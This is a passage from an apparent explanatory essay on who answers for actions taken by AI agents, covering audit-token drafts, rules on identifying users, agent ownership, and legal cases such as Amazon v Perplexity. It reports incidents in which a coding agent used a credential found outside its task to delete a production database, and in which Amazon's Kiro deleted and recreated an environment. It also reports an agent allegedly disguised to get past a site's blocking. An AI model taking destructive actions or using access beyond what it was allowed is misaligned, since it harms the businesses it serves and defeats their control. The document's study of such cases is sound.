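If Ana had typed "3318" herself, she could hardly deny asking for the payment, unless someone else had been using her account. She could still say it was a mistake. The records would settle the engineer's question but not the lawyer's, as McCullagh and Caelli would expect.

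Kühlewind and Birkholz confuse the user with the agent in their sample token. They write that a human user is the subject of every token for a job, which matches the delegation tokens described earlier. But the sample token has `"sub": "agent-42"`, and the user appears only in a list inside a separate audit field. The token also has no `act` claim, although they say the cryptographic chain of delegation belongs there. A payment service that logs only the subject would record the agent as if it had acted on its own behalf.

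This looks like an oversight. The draft calls its field names placeholders, and the sample token expires in May 2024 even though the permission inside it lasts until May 2026. Still, developers often copy samples, and the error affects the one field most services are likely to log.

### What the design can't fix

Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their architecture fails if a hostile service does not record what happened at its boundary. If the payment service kept no action record, the company would have only the agent's account of events and a bank statement.

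The other problem the draft acknowledges is collusion. If one company runs the agent, the payment service, the auditing service and the transparency log, its staff could invent all four records with matching trace numbers. The draft suggests registering records with several transparency services and checking that they agree, which helps only if the company doesn't control them all. A supplier in a dispute with the company would be right to give more weight to the bank's records.

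The draft also does not attempt to solve alignment, the problem of making the model behind the agent pursue the goals its users want. It covers only investigation after the fact, so the complete set of records for pay-0214 would explain the payment but would not have stopped it.

Following a person's identity from one organisation to another is hard even without agents. According to NIST's *SP 800 53 v5 1 derived OSCAL*, the full text of its control catalogue, the first system often records who made a request, while later systems record only that it came from an authorised person, because preserving the identity is difficult and affects performance and privacy. Older credentials add to the difficulty, which any company with an old payment system would have to address. In May, Sweeney (2026), an engineer responding to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on chains where one step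 uses a cookie or an API key.

### Progress at the IETF

The draft is still an individual submission and lists the record formats it describes as future work. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to discuss forming a working group (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The other proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, and they expected about 100 people to attend. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including those on OAuth and workload identity, and suggested sharing the draft charter with related groups.

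The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, and the public history of the request includes no reason. A session still took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, after talks on end users, cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting on December 1, was worried that traceability could let services link a person's activities in different parts of life. In early December, it was still unclear whether the session would lead to a working group.

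## Accountability inside an organisation

Even with perfect audit records for the $48,000 payment, the company would know only what happened. Somebody would still have to answer for the payment, and that may not be whoever made it. When a new clerk pays a bill twice, the clerk's manager usually has to explain it too.

Many companies use a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed) to record who does each task and who answers for the result. The people who do the work are "responsible", and normally just one person is "accountable", meaning they answer for the result. An agent can do the work, but it has no job, pay or reputation to lose, so a company gains little by holding it accountable. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would give AI systems something to lose, but nobody has set one up yet.

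Companies often leave the accountable column blank for agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe chains of agents that pass instructions and credentials along while accountability is "rarely explicitly assigned". In the invented case, the finance director could reasonably turn to at least six people or groups:

| Who | What they decided | What they can fairly answer for |
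|---|---|---|
| Ana, who may have requested the payment | What to ask the agent for | Whether she asked for this payment and gave the right supplier |
| The finance systems manager, who owns "svc-payments" | Who and what may use the account | The shared key, and the account's power to pay any supplier any amount |
| The approver, if there was one | Whether this payment should go ahead | The approval, if the request showed the true details and left time to read them |
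| The team that configured the agent | Its prompt, tools, schedule and limits | How the agent handles vague requests and suspicious invoices |
| Security staff | The rules for keys, access and logs | Allowing a shared key, if they knew about it or should have |
| The executive in charge of finance | Whether to let an agent make payments, and what to spend on controls | Accepting the risk |

Several people may have to answer at once, for different things. The company can't fairly ask Ana to explain the payment until it has some evidence that she requested it. The manager has to explain why the key was shared, even if nobody ever finds out who used it that night.

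### Rules that require a name

Several rules already require organisations to trace actions to individuals, though they were written mostly with human users in mind. One of the broadest is IA-2, from the same NIST catalogue as the non-repudiation control AU-10. As reproduced in FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication (IA)*, it requires organisations to "uniquely identify and authenticate organizational users" and then "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". FedRAMP vets cloud services for US federal agencies.

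The control's wording on processes covers the invoice agent when it works for Ana, because the company must be able to link the agent's process to her. It doesn't clearly cover a scheduled run. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Identification and Authentication (Organizational Users)*, limits "organizational users" to employees and people of similar standing, such as contractors. An agent therefore can't be a user, only a process acting for one, and a run scheduled for 02:14 may have no user to act for. NIST recognises that processes also run on behalf of groups and roles, but says only that organisations "may" require unique identification of individuals in group accounts.

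Another control, IA-9, would fill this gap because it requires unique identification of the services and applications the organisation selects. FedRAMP lists IA-9 but does not include it in any of its baselines, the sets of controls that cloud services must meet. A cloud company could therefore satisfy every identification control in those baselines while its scheduled agents shared one identity.

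IA-2 also has an add-on under which organisations "require users to be individually authenticated before granting access" to a shared account. FedRAMP includes it in its Class C and Class D baselines but not in Class B. If Ben had to log in as himself to fetch the svc-payments key, the company would know when he fetched it, but not what he did with it afterwards.

NIST plans versions of the catalogue for single agents and for systems of several agents. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, by October 20 the project had released an outline only for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies.

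The US health privacy law HIPAA is shorter and vaguer. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires organisations that hold electronic health records to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". It also restricts access to "persons or software programs" with the right permissions, so it clearly allows for programs that read health records. Whether a program needs its own number depends on whether it is a "user", which the regulations define as "a person or entity with authorized access". An agent isn't obviously an entity in that sense, but a hospital that gave each agent its own number would meet the requirement under either reading.

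PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, comes closest to describing svc-payments. Requirement 8.2.2 allows shared accounts only as an exception, with management's approval, and requires that "every action taken is attributable to an individual user". Requirement 8.6.1 applies nearly the same conditions, including attribution to an individual, to application and system accounts that a person can log in to by hand. It became mandatory at the end of March 2025.

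The distinction between a person logging in and a program running made sense when programs followed fixed scripts. Requirement 8.6.1 is meant to control uses like Ben's sending a payment by hand with the key, although calling an API with a key isn't quite a login. It doesn't cover the nightly script. The agent uses the account as a program does but chooses its actions more as Ben does, and 8.6.1 doesn't specify whether to treat it as a person or a program. PCI DSS applies only to systems that handle or could affect card data, so a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer may be able to ignore it for this account.

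The US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, are the strictest about tying actions to individual people. Companies that make drugs or medical devices must keep time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions", and each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual". An agent therefore can't have a signature of its own. Companies must also have written policies that "hold individuals accountable and responsible for actions initiated under their electronic signatures". So if Ben worked at a drug company and let an agent sign a batch record with his credentials, he would answer for it under the company's own policy. Part 11 doesn't specify whether an agent that only enters data counts as an "operator".

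The EU's AI Act regulates the AI system's records rather than the user's account. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and those who supply or deploy the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs record what the system did, and the Act requires them to identify people only for remote biometric identification, where they must identify whoever verified the results. An invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, since the Act's list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

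Kurtz and Krawiecka, writing in April, expected the high-risk duties to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### A named owner for each agent

Many security specialists want every agent to have a named human owner. The agent's directory entry would name an employee who must know what the agent is for, review its permissions and explain its mistakes. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest linking "specific user identities" to agents to "maintain accountability for the actions of automated systems".

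The agent's principal is whoever made the request it is working on, such as Ana or Carla, but its owner stays the same. A fixed owner is useful for scheduled runs, where there is no person for a delegation token to name. An owner who expects to answer for the agent also has a reason to ask for a key with narrower permissions before anything goes wrong.

It can be hard to decide who should own an agent. Brilliance Security Magazine's *AI Agent Ownership* lists as possible owners the engineers who developed the model, the outside software company that deploys it, and the human resources, security or IT team that controls the data. An outside company can owe contractual duties, but it can't report to the finance director as staff do, so the owner should at least be an employee.

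An agent can keep running after its owner leaves the company. If the finance systems manager resigns in June, the agent will still be paying invoices in July under the manager's name. IA-5, another NIST control, requires organisations to change the credentials of group accounts when their membership changes. That would stop the former manager from using the key, but it wouldn't give the agent a new owner. The company could make the transfer of ownership part of the leaving process and suspend any agent that has had no owner for, say, two weeks. Naming a job title instead of a person would avoid the paperwork, but the agent would have no owner while the job was vacant.

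A more serious problem is an owner who has no real control over the agent. Suppose the company makes the finance systems manager the owner of the invoice agent, but Ben's team writes its prompt, a vendor updates its model and security staff decide who gets the key. The manager would have to answer for an agent that other people can change without asking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this kind of problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the system and the people who built it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the controls. Public discussion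 concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish argues that this hid automation's part in the crash, since pilots of automated planes get less practice at flying by hand.

Approvers are at particular risk of being blamed for actions they could do little to prevent. NIST's warning about people who click "allow" by reflex is partly about weak evidence, but it also applies to blame. If a company sends Ana 300 approval requests an hour, she takes the blame for the agent's payments but has little power to stop the bad ones.

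There is still a reasonable argument for holding owners accountable. Organisations routinely hold senior people to account for things they didn't do themselves, and a manager who can't avoid blame by pleading ignorance will try harder to find out what the agent is doing. But this only works for people who can demand changes. An executive who dislikes answering for a shared key can pay for separate ones, while Ana can only stop using the agent.

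A company should make someone the agent's owner only if that person can read its traces, narrow its permissions and switch it off. If nobody lower down can do these things, ownership should move to someone more senior. The AI Act similarly requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also discusses who is in a position to act on each risk it covers. Its simplest category is a system in which one organisation governs every agent. A company in that position can't say it was unable to fix a problem, even if the employee it named as owner lacked the power to do so.

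### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a Railway token it found in a file unrelated to the task.

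Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says PocketOS didn't know the token could also delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups appeared to vanish with the database, and PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's API treated it like any command from a person or an automated script. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes the log entry, but the token alone couldn't have shown that an agent was using it. Both attribute the deletion to the agent without doubt, presumably because Cursor's record of the session contained the command, but they disagree about who should answer for it.

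Crane blames Cursor for marketing guardrails that didn't work, and Railway for letting one unconfirmed call destroy a volume, keeping backups in the same volume and giving every token full power. Crane left the model's developer for another article. Abdelwahab emphasises that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab also contradicts Crane by saying that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

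When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" in its instructions. Crane gives a lot of weight to this answer, which the article calls a confession. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation of an earlier action whether or not the explanation is accurate, and a question from an angry user is likely to prompt an apology. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, but the deletion wasn't a git command. The confession doesn't make anyone accountable either. The agent couldn't call the rental firms, compensate them for their lost Saturday or act differently in future unless somebody changed its setup.

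It seems fairer to look at what each party could have changed. Only Railway could have delayed deletions made through its API. Its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway extended this to the API after the incident. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent and stored a backup with another provider. NIST's catalogue forbids leaving unencrypted static credentials in applications or "other forms of static storage", and PocketOS would have been wise to follow that rule even if nothing obliged it to. Crane had to answer to PocketOS's customers, having chosen the tools and created the token. But Crane couldn't reasonably have guessed that a token for web domains could delete a database.

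Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab, and changed its API so that deletions no longer take backups with them at once.

### Amazon and Kiro

The other incident took place inside a much larger company. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to explore their costs. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving one of Amazon's AI tools.

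Amazon published a reply the next day. It called the interruption brief and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and Amazon argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries.

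In its reply, Amazon didn't say whose credential Kiro used. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So Kiro probably acted with the engineer's access. If it also used the engineer's login, the main log may have recorded everything Kiro did under the engineer's name. The OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that this creates an "accountability vacuum". Amazon evidently knew that Kiro was involved, so in that case it must have had other evidence, such as Kiro's own records or what the engineers told it. Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage but hasn't published it.

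Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to. Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. It could have found such evidence only if its records separated the agents' changes from the engineers', and a log that lists both under the engineer's name doesn't separate them.

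"User error" is also an odd description of a role that was too broad. It implies that the person using the tool was at fault, but engineers don't normally set their own permissions, and Amazon itself called the problem one of access control. Whoever configured the role, and whoever allowed production changes without a second person's approval, contributed more to the problem. At least in the public account, this looks a lot like Elish's crumple zone, although Amazon didn't name the engineer, and its remedies, mandatory peer review and staff training, dealt mostly with how the organisation worked.

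The two sides also disagree about the second incident. Amazon told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its own post, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible only if an internal AWS problem doesn't count as affecting AWS.

GeekWire reported that the dispute had become an example of the question of "who — or what — is responsible" when an agent makes a mistake. A similar argument followed outages on Amazon's retail website in March. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one outage involved inaccurate advice an agent had taken from an old wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and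 that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake. But if the company decides internally that AI wasn't a factor, the people who configure its agents have less to answer for, and outsiders can't check that decision without seeing the records.

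### Who answers for the $48,000

The company in the invented case might start with Ana or Ben because they are easy to name. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that few organisations would hold Ana responsible, and they would usually be right not to. If she asked for a payment to supplier 3381 and the agent paid 3318, she did nothing wrong, and the team that configured the agent should explain why nothing caught the switch. If she typed 3318 herself, she should answer for the typing error, but someone else should explain why swapping two digits was enough to send $48,000 to the wrong supplier.

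Ben is in a worse position if he sent the payment by hand, since he chose to use a service account for it. If he didn't, he may still have to answer for rewriting the agent's prompt, but only if the prompt contributed to the error. Knowing the key isn't enough to blame him for the payment, because the script and the agent had it too, and he probably got it because his job required it.

If the company can't tell which of the four possibilities is true, the finance systems manager should answer for that. The manager owned svc-payments and could see, or could have found out, that a script, an agent and an engineer were sharing its key. This might let Ben escape blame if he was careless, but it would also give the manager a strong reason to issue him his own credential before another payment goes missing.

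The manager may also have a good answer. Suppose the manager took over the account in the spring, asked in writing for separate credentials and offered to turn off the agent until they were ready, but the executive in charge of finance refused because the quarter's invoices were late. In that case, the executive made the decision that left the company unable to trace the payment, and should be the one to explain that decision to the board.

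## Whose act it is in law

The company can decide internally who should explain the $48,000 payment, but the bank that sent the money and the supplier that received it need to know whether the payment was the company's act. Courts decide this before they consider fault. For example, a company is bound by a contract its director signs, even if no one was careless, but generally not by one with a forged signature.

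Under long-standing rules, a company acts through its legal agents, people with authority in law to act for it, including most employees when they are doing their jobs. Actual authority is what the company has allowed a person to do. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the person may do because of something the company said or did, and it can bind the company even without actual authority. Lawyers have applied these rules to software mostly by analogy.

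### A tool or a legal agent

The program can be compared to a tool or to an employee. If it is a tool, like a pen or a cash register, whatever it does counts as an act of the person using it. If it is more like an employee, it is something like a legal agent, and its acts bind its principal only if they fall within its authority.

Whether the law treats an agent like an employee or as a tool matters most when the agent goes wrong. Suppose the company lets the invoice agent agree to purchases of up to $10,000, a supplier knows about the limit, and the agent orders $48,000 of goods from that supplier. If the agent is like an employee, the order was outside both its actual and its apparent authority, so the company can disown it. If the agent is a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the company would need another argument, such as mistake.

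The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law that courts often follow, adopts the tool model. It calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" because a program isn't a person with the legal capacity to hold rights and take on obligations (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). A legal agent owes its principal loyalty and can be sued for breaking that duty, neither of which makes sense for a program with no legal existence.

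Samir Chopra and Laurence White replied in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that a legal agent needs less capacity than this suggests. Slaves in Roman law could make contracts for their masters even though they weren't legal persons. Chopra and White thought the rules on authority would suit autonomous software better than a rule that binds the user to every output, however strange. Their approach is fairer to the user but leaves the other party worse off. If an employee exceeds their authority and the employer isn't liable, the other party can usually sue the employee. They can't sue the invoice agent unless the law gives it assets of its own, as the A-corp would.

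Wu accepts the Restatement's view of software but suggests that a user's legal agent might be the AI provider, because a company can hold or exceed authority and code can't. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Wu cites, describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and would hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. Their approach mostly concerns fault, but it would also let a court hold someone responsible without first finding that the program has a mind.

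### Contracts that no person reads

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It follows the tool model, although it confusingly calls the tool an "electronic agent". The term covers any program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it, so it includes both the nightly payment script and the invoice agent.

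Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. A contract therefore doesn't need a human decision on both sides at the moment of agreement, but section 14 doesn't determine whose contract it is.

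Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". This can be proved in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the sender. According to the drafters' official comments, a person's acts include those of human legal agents and of electronic agents, such as a computer that sends out purchase orders by itself when stock runs low.

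The drafters also wrote that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". But in their comments they acknowledged that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents that act autonomously, not just automatically, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court therefore has some room to treat the invoice agent differently from the script, though the statute doesn't specify how.

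The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, with AI in mind. It has no force until a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result alone isn't enough to change that.

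A separate article limits the effect of this. Suppose the invoice agent orders $48,000 worth of paper when the company needs $480 worth. The order is still the company's, but the supplier can't rely on it if the company couldn't reasonably have expected the agent to do this and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. A stationer that has sold the company $480 worth of paper every month for years probably couldn't rely on the order, though a new supplier might be able to. This gives the company much of the protection that Chopra and White wanted from the legal-agent model, without the fiction that software has authority.

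### Whose knowledge counts

The UNCITRAL test depends on what each side knew, and a program doesn't know anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on its side cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and its software began automatically buying ether for traders whose accounts appeared to hold too little collateral. B2C2's trading program sold them the ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data.

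Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, a contract can be void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a term. Both sides had traded through programs, so the judges had to choose a person whose knowledge would count. The majority chose B2C2's programmer and considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't expected anyone to make a mistake like this, so B2C2 won. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

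The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The programmer of such a program has in effect made every later decision in advance. The invoice agent isn't deterministic, and it has no single programmer. One firm trained the model, another may have written the harness, Ben wrote the prompt and Ana may have typed the request. A court that followed *Quoine* closely might settle on Ben, even though he had never thought about supplier 3318. Mance's approach looks easier to apply to agents because it doesn't require choosing one of these parties.

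### What a shared key shows

In section 9, "person" includes a company. The shared API key is weak evidence of whether Ben or Ana placed an order. But every known user of the key belongs to the company, so the key may be all a supplier needs to show that the order was the company's.

UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) goes further. Its Article 13, which McCullagh and Caelli criticised, covers messages from someone whose relationship with a company gave them access to the method it uses to identify its own messages. The recipient may treat such a message as the company's, unless the recipient knew or should have known that it wasn't. If Ben sent an order with the shared key, he would fit this description, whether or not anyone had told him he could place orders.

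Having the key doesn't by itself give Ben actual authority. Apparent authority is also hard to apply, because it rests on an outsider's belief about a particular person, and the supplier's computer received no information about Ben. The more natural argument is that the company, by registering the key and leaving it active, told the supplier to treat requests made with it as genuine. Many services put this in their terms and make the customer responsible for all use of its keys.

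Someone using a borrowed login may also need permission from more than one party. According to Wu, the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that opening an account for someone gives rights to that person and to their legal agents, who may use the login only for the account holder's purposes. US courts have been less permissive. In *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), users had voluntarily shared their Facebook logins with a company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*. So if Ana gave an outside firm her login to a supplier's website, her consent might not be enough.

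### A chatbot's promise

A machine's statement can also count as a statement by the person or company that deploys it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights with Air Canada after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page on the same site where Air Canada stated that it didn't give the reduction after travel. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim against it in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

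Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

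Air Canada's argument would also have failed if the chatbot had been treated as its legal agent, because the airline would normally have answered for the same promise made by an employee at the ticket desk. To avoid liability, it needed the chatbot to be unconnected to it, which is implausible for part of its own website. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this part of the reasoning is hard to fault. Whether the airline had taken enough care was a separate question of negligence.

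### Amazon and the undisclosed shopper

Air Canada was the only possible speaker in its case, but the law could attribute a shopping agent's actions to at least two parties, the customer and the company that provides the agent. A US court has now had to choose between them.

The AI startup Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can tell the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon, and it works inside the user's own account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. One way for an agent to identify itself is through the user-agent string, a short description of itself that a browser sends with each request. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon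 complained that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a human customer's.

Amazon had warned Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't welcome in the store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon later sent a formal demand to stop. For a while, Amazon could also identify the Assistant even though it carried no label. Wu cites a court filing in which Amazon's engineers described building a "digital fingerprint" of Comet from network traffic and browser data. Amazon blocked the Assistant until Perplexity allegedly disguised it.

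In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), the core of the complaint was that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet, its AI tool, was shopping for a real person. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

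To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California found that Amazon would probably succeed. Following *Power Ventures*, she reasoned that Perplexity needed permission from both the customers and Amazon, and Amazon had withdrawn its permission. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, barred Perplexity from using agents in customers' Amazon accounts and told it to delete the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

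At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. This analogy is close to the legal-agent model, with Perplexity as the person the customer sends to the shop. Perplexity preferred a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at the checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

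### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The court sided with Perplexity on August 4, 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. It found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't address the dispute over permission that had decided the case in the lower court.

The judges first looked at how the data travels, which the law firm WSGR describes most fully. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the page. The browser carries out the next step, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court took much of this description from a brief by a group that included the digital rights organisation EFF.

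The Supreme Court had already held, in *Van Buren v United States* (2021), that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it. The federal law punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person or a company. They considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it couldn't be the one that entered. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, which the judges didn't consider entry either. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers "with the help of the Assistant".

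The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made it a crime for customers to help Perplexity gain access, and the court doubted that Congress had intended that. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, even though the state law defines access more broadly. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges, who thought customers would blame the Assistant, not Amazon, if it made shopping worse.

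The routing of the data settled who was using the Assistant. Calling it a tool doesn't settle that, since the customer and Perplexity both send it instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that *Power Ventures* was decided differently partly because the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. But many agents now run on their provider's computers. If a customer asks such an agent for the same toaster, the provider could be the one accessing the store, though the customer might notice no difference.

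Wu thinks this makes the test unstable and would ask whose errand the agent was running. If it was the customer's, the provider would presumptively share the customer's permission, wherever the software runs. A provider that used the session for its own ends would lose that protection. This test seems closer to how people think about errands, but it's harder for Amazon to apply because Amazon never sees the instruction that defines the errand. Wu answers that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through a lawsuit. The outcome would then depend on the provider's prompt logs, which two large companies could tolerate but others would find expensive.

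### What the ruling leaves open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They ruled on one product under two anti-hacking laws, and at that stage they had to decide only whether Amazon was likely to succeed. They expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to be the one gaining entry. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition among the claims a website might still bring.

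On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). A software trade group supported the request, arguing that the August ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator answers for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court denied the request on September 10, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

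Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the filing and a separate action against Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, with a popup telling users that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the disputed statement was about how requests reach Amazon, it would concern the fact that the appeal depended on.

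The popup also points to a problem the ruling leaves for customers. If the customer is accessing the site, they are the obvious person to hold to its terms, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access that way. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon may close such users' accounts, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant. This is presumably because those users also buy things from Amazon.

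The law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could use the anti-hacking laws against its own customers, in comments on a post about the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court had worried that customers would become accomplices to Perplexity's access, but its solution treats the customers as the ones accessing Amazon. They have a good defence because Amazon gave them their accounts, and *Van Buren* held that a police sergeant who was entitled to search a database didn't commit this crime by searching it for a forbidden reason. Using a forbidden browser looks like a similar breach of the rules. A small risk remains because the Supreme Court left open whether limits in a contract can ever count.

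The ruling also doesn't address an agent that goes beyond the user's request. If a customer asks for a toaster and the Assistant opens the customer's medical orders, the customer didn't intend that and, on the ruling's reasoning, Perplexity didn't access anything. The federal law requires intentional access, so possibly nobody has broken it. Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, but the court didn't need to answer that to decide the case.

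### Can the company disown the $48,000?
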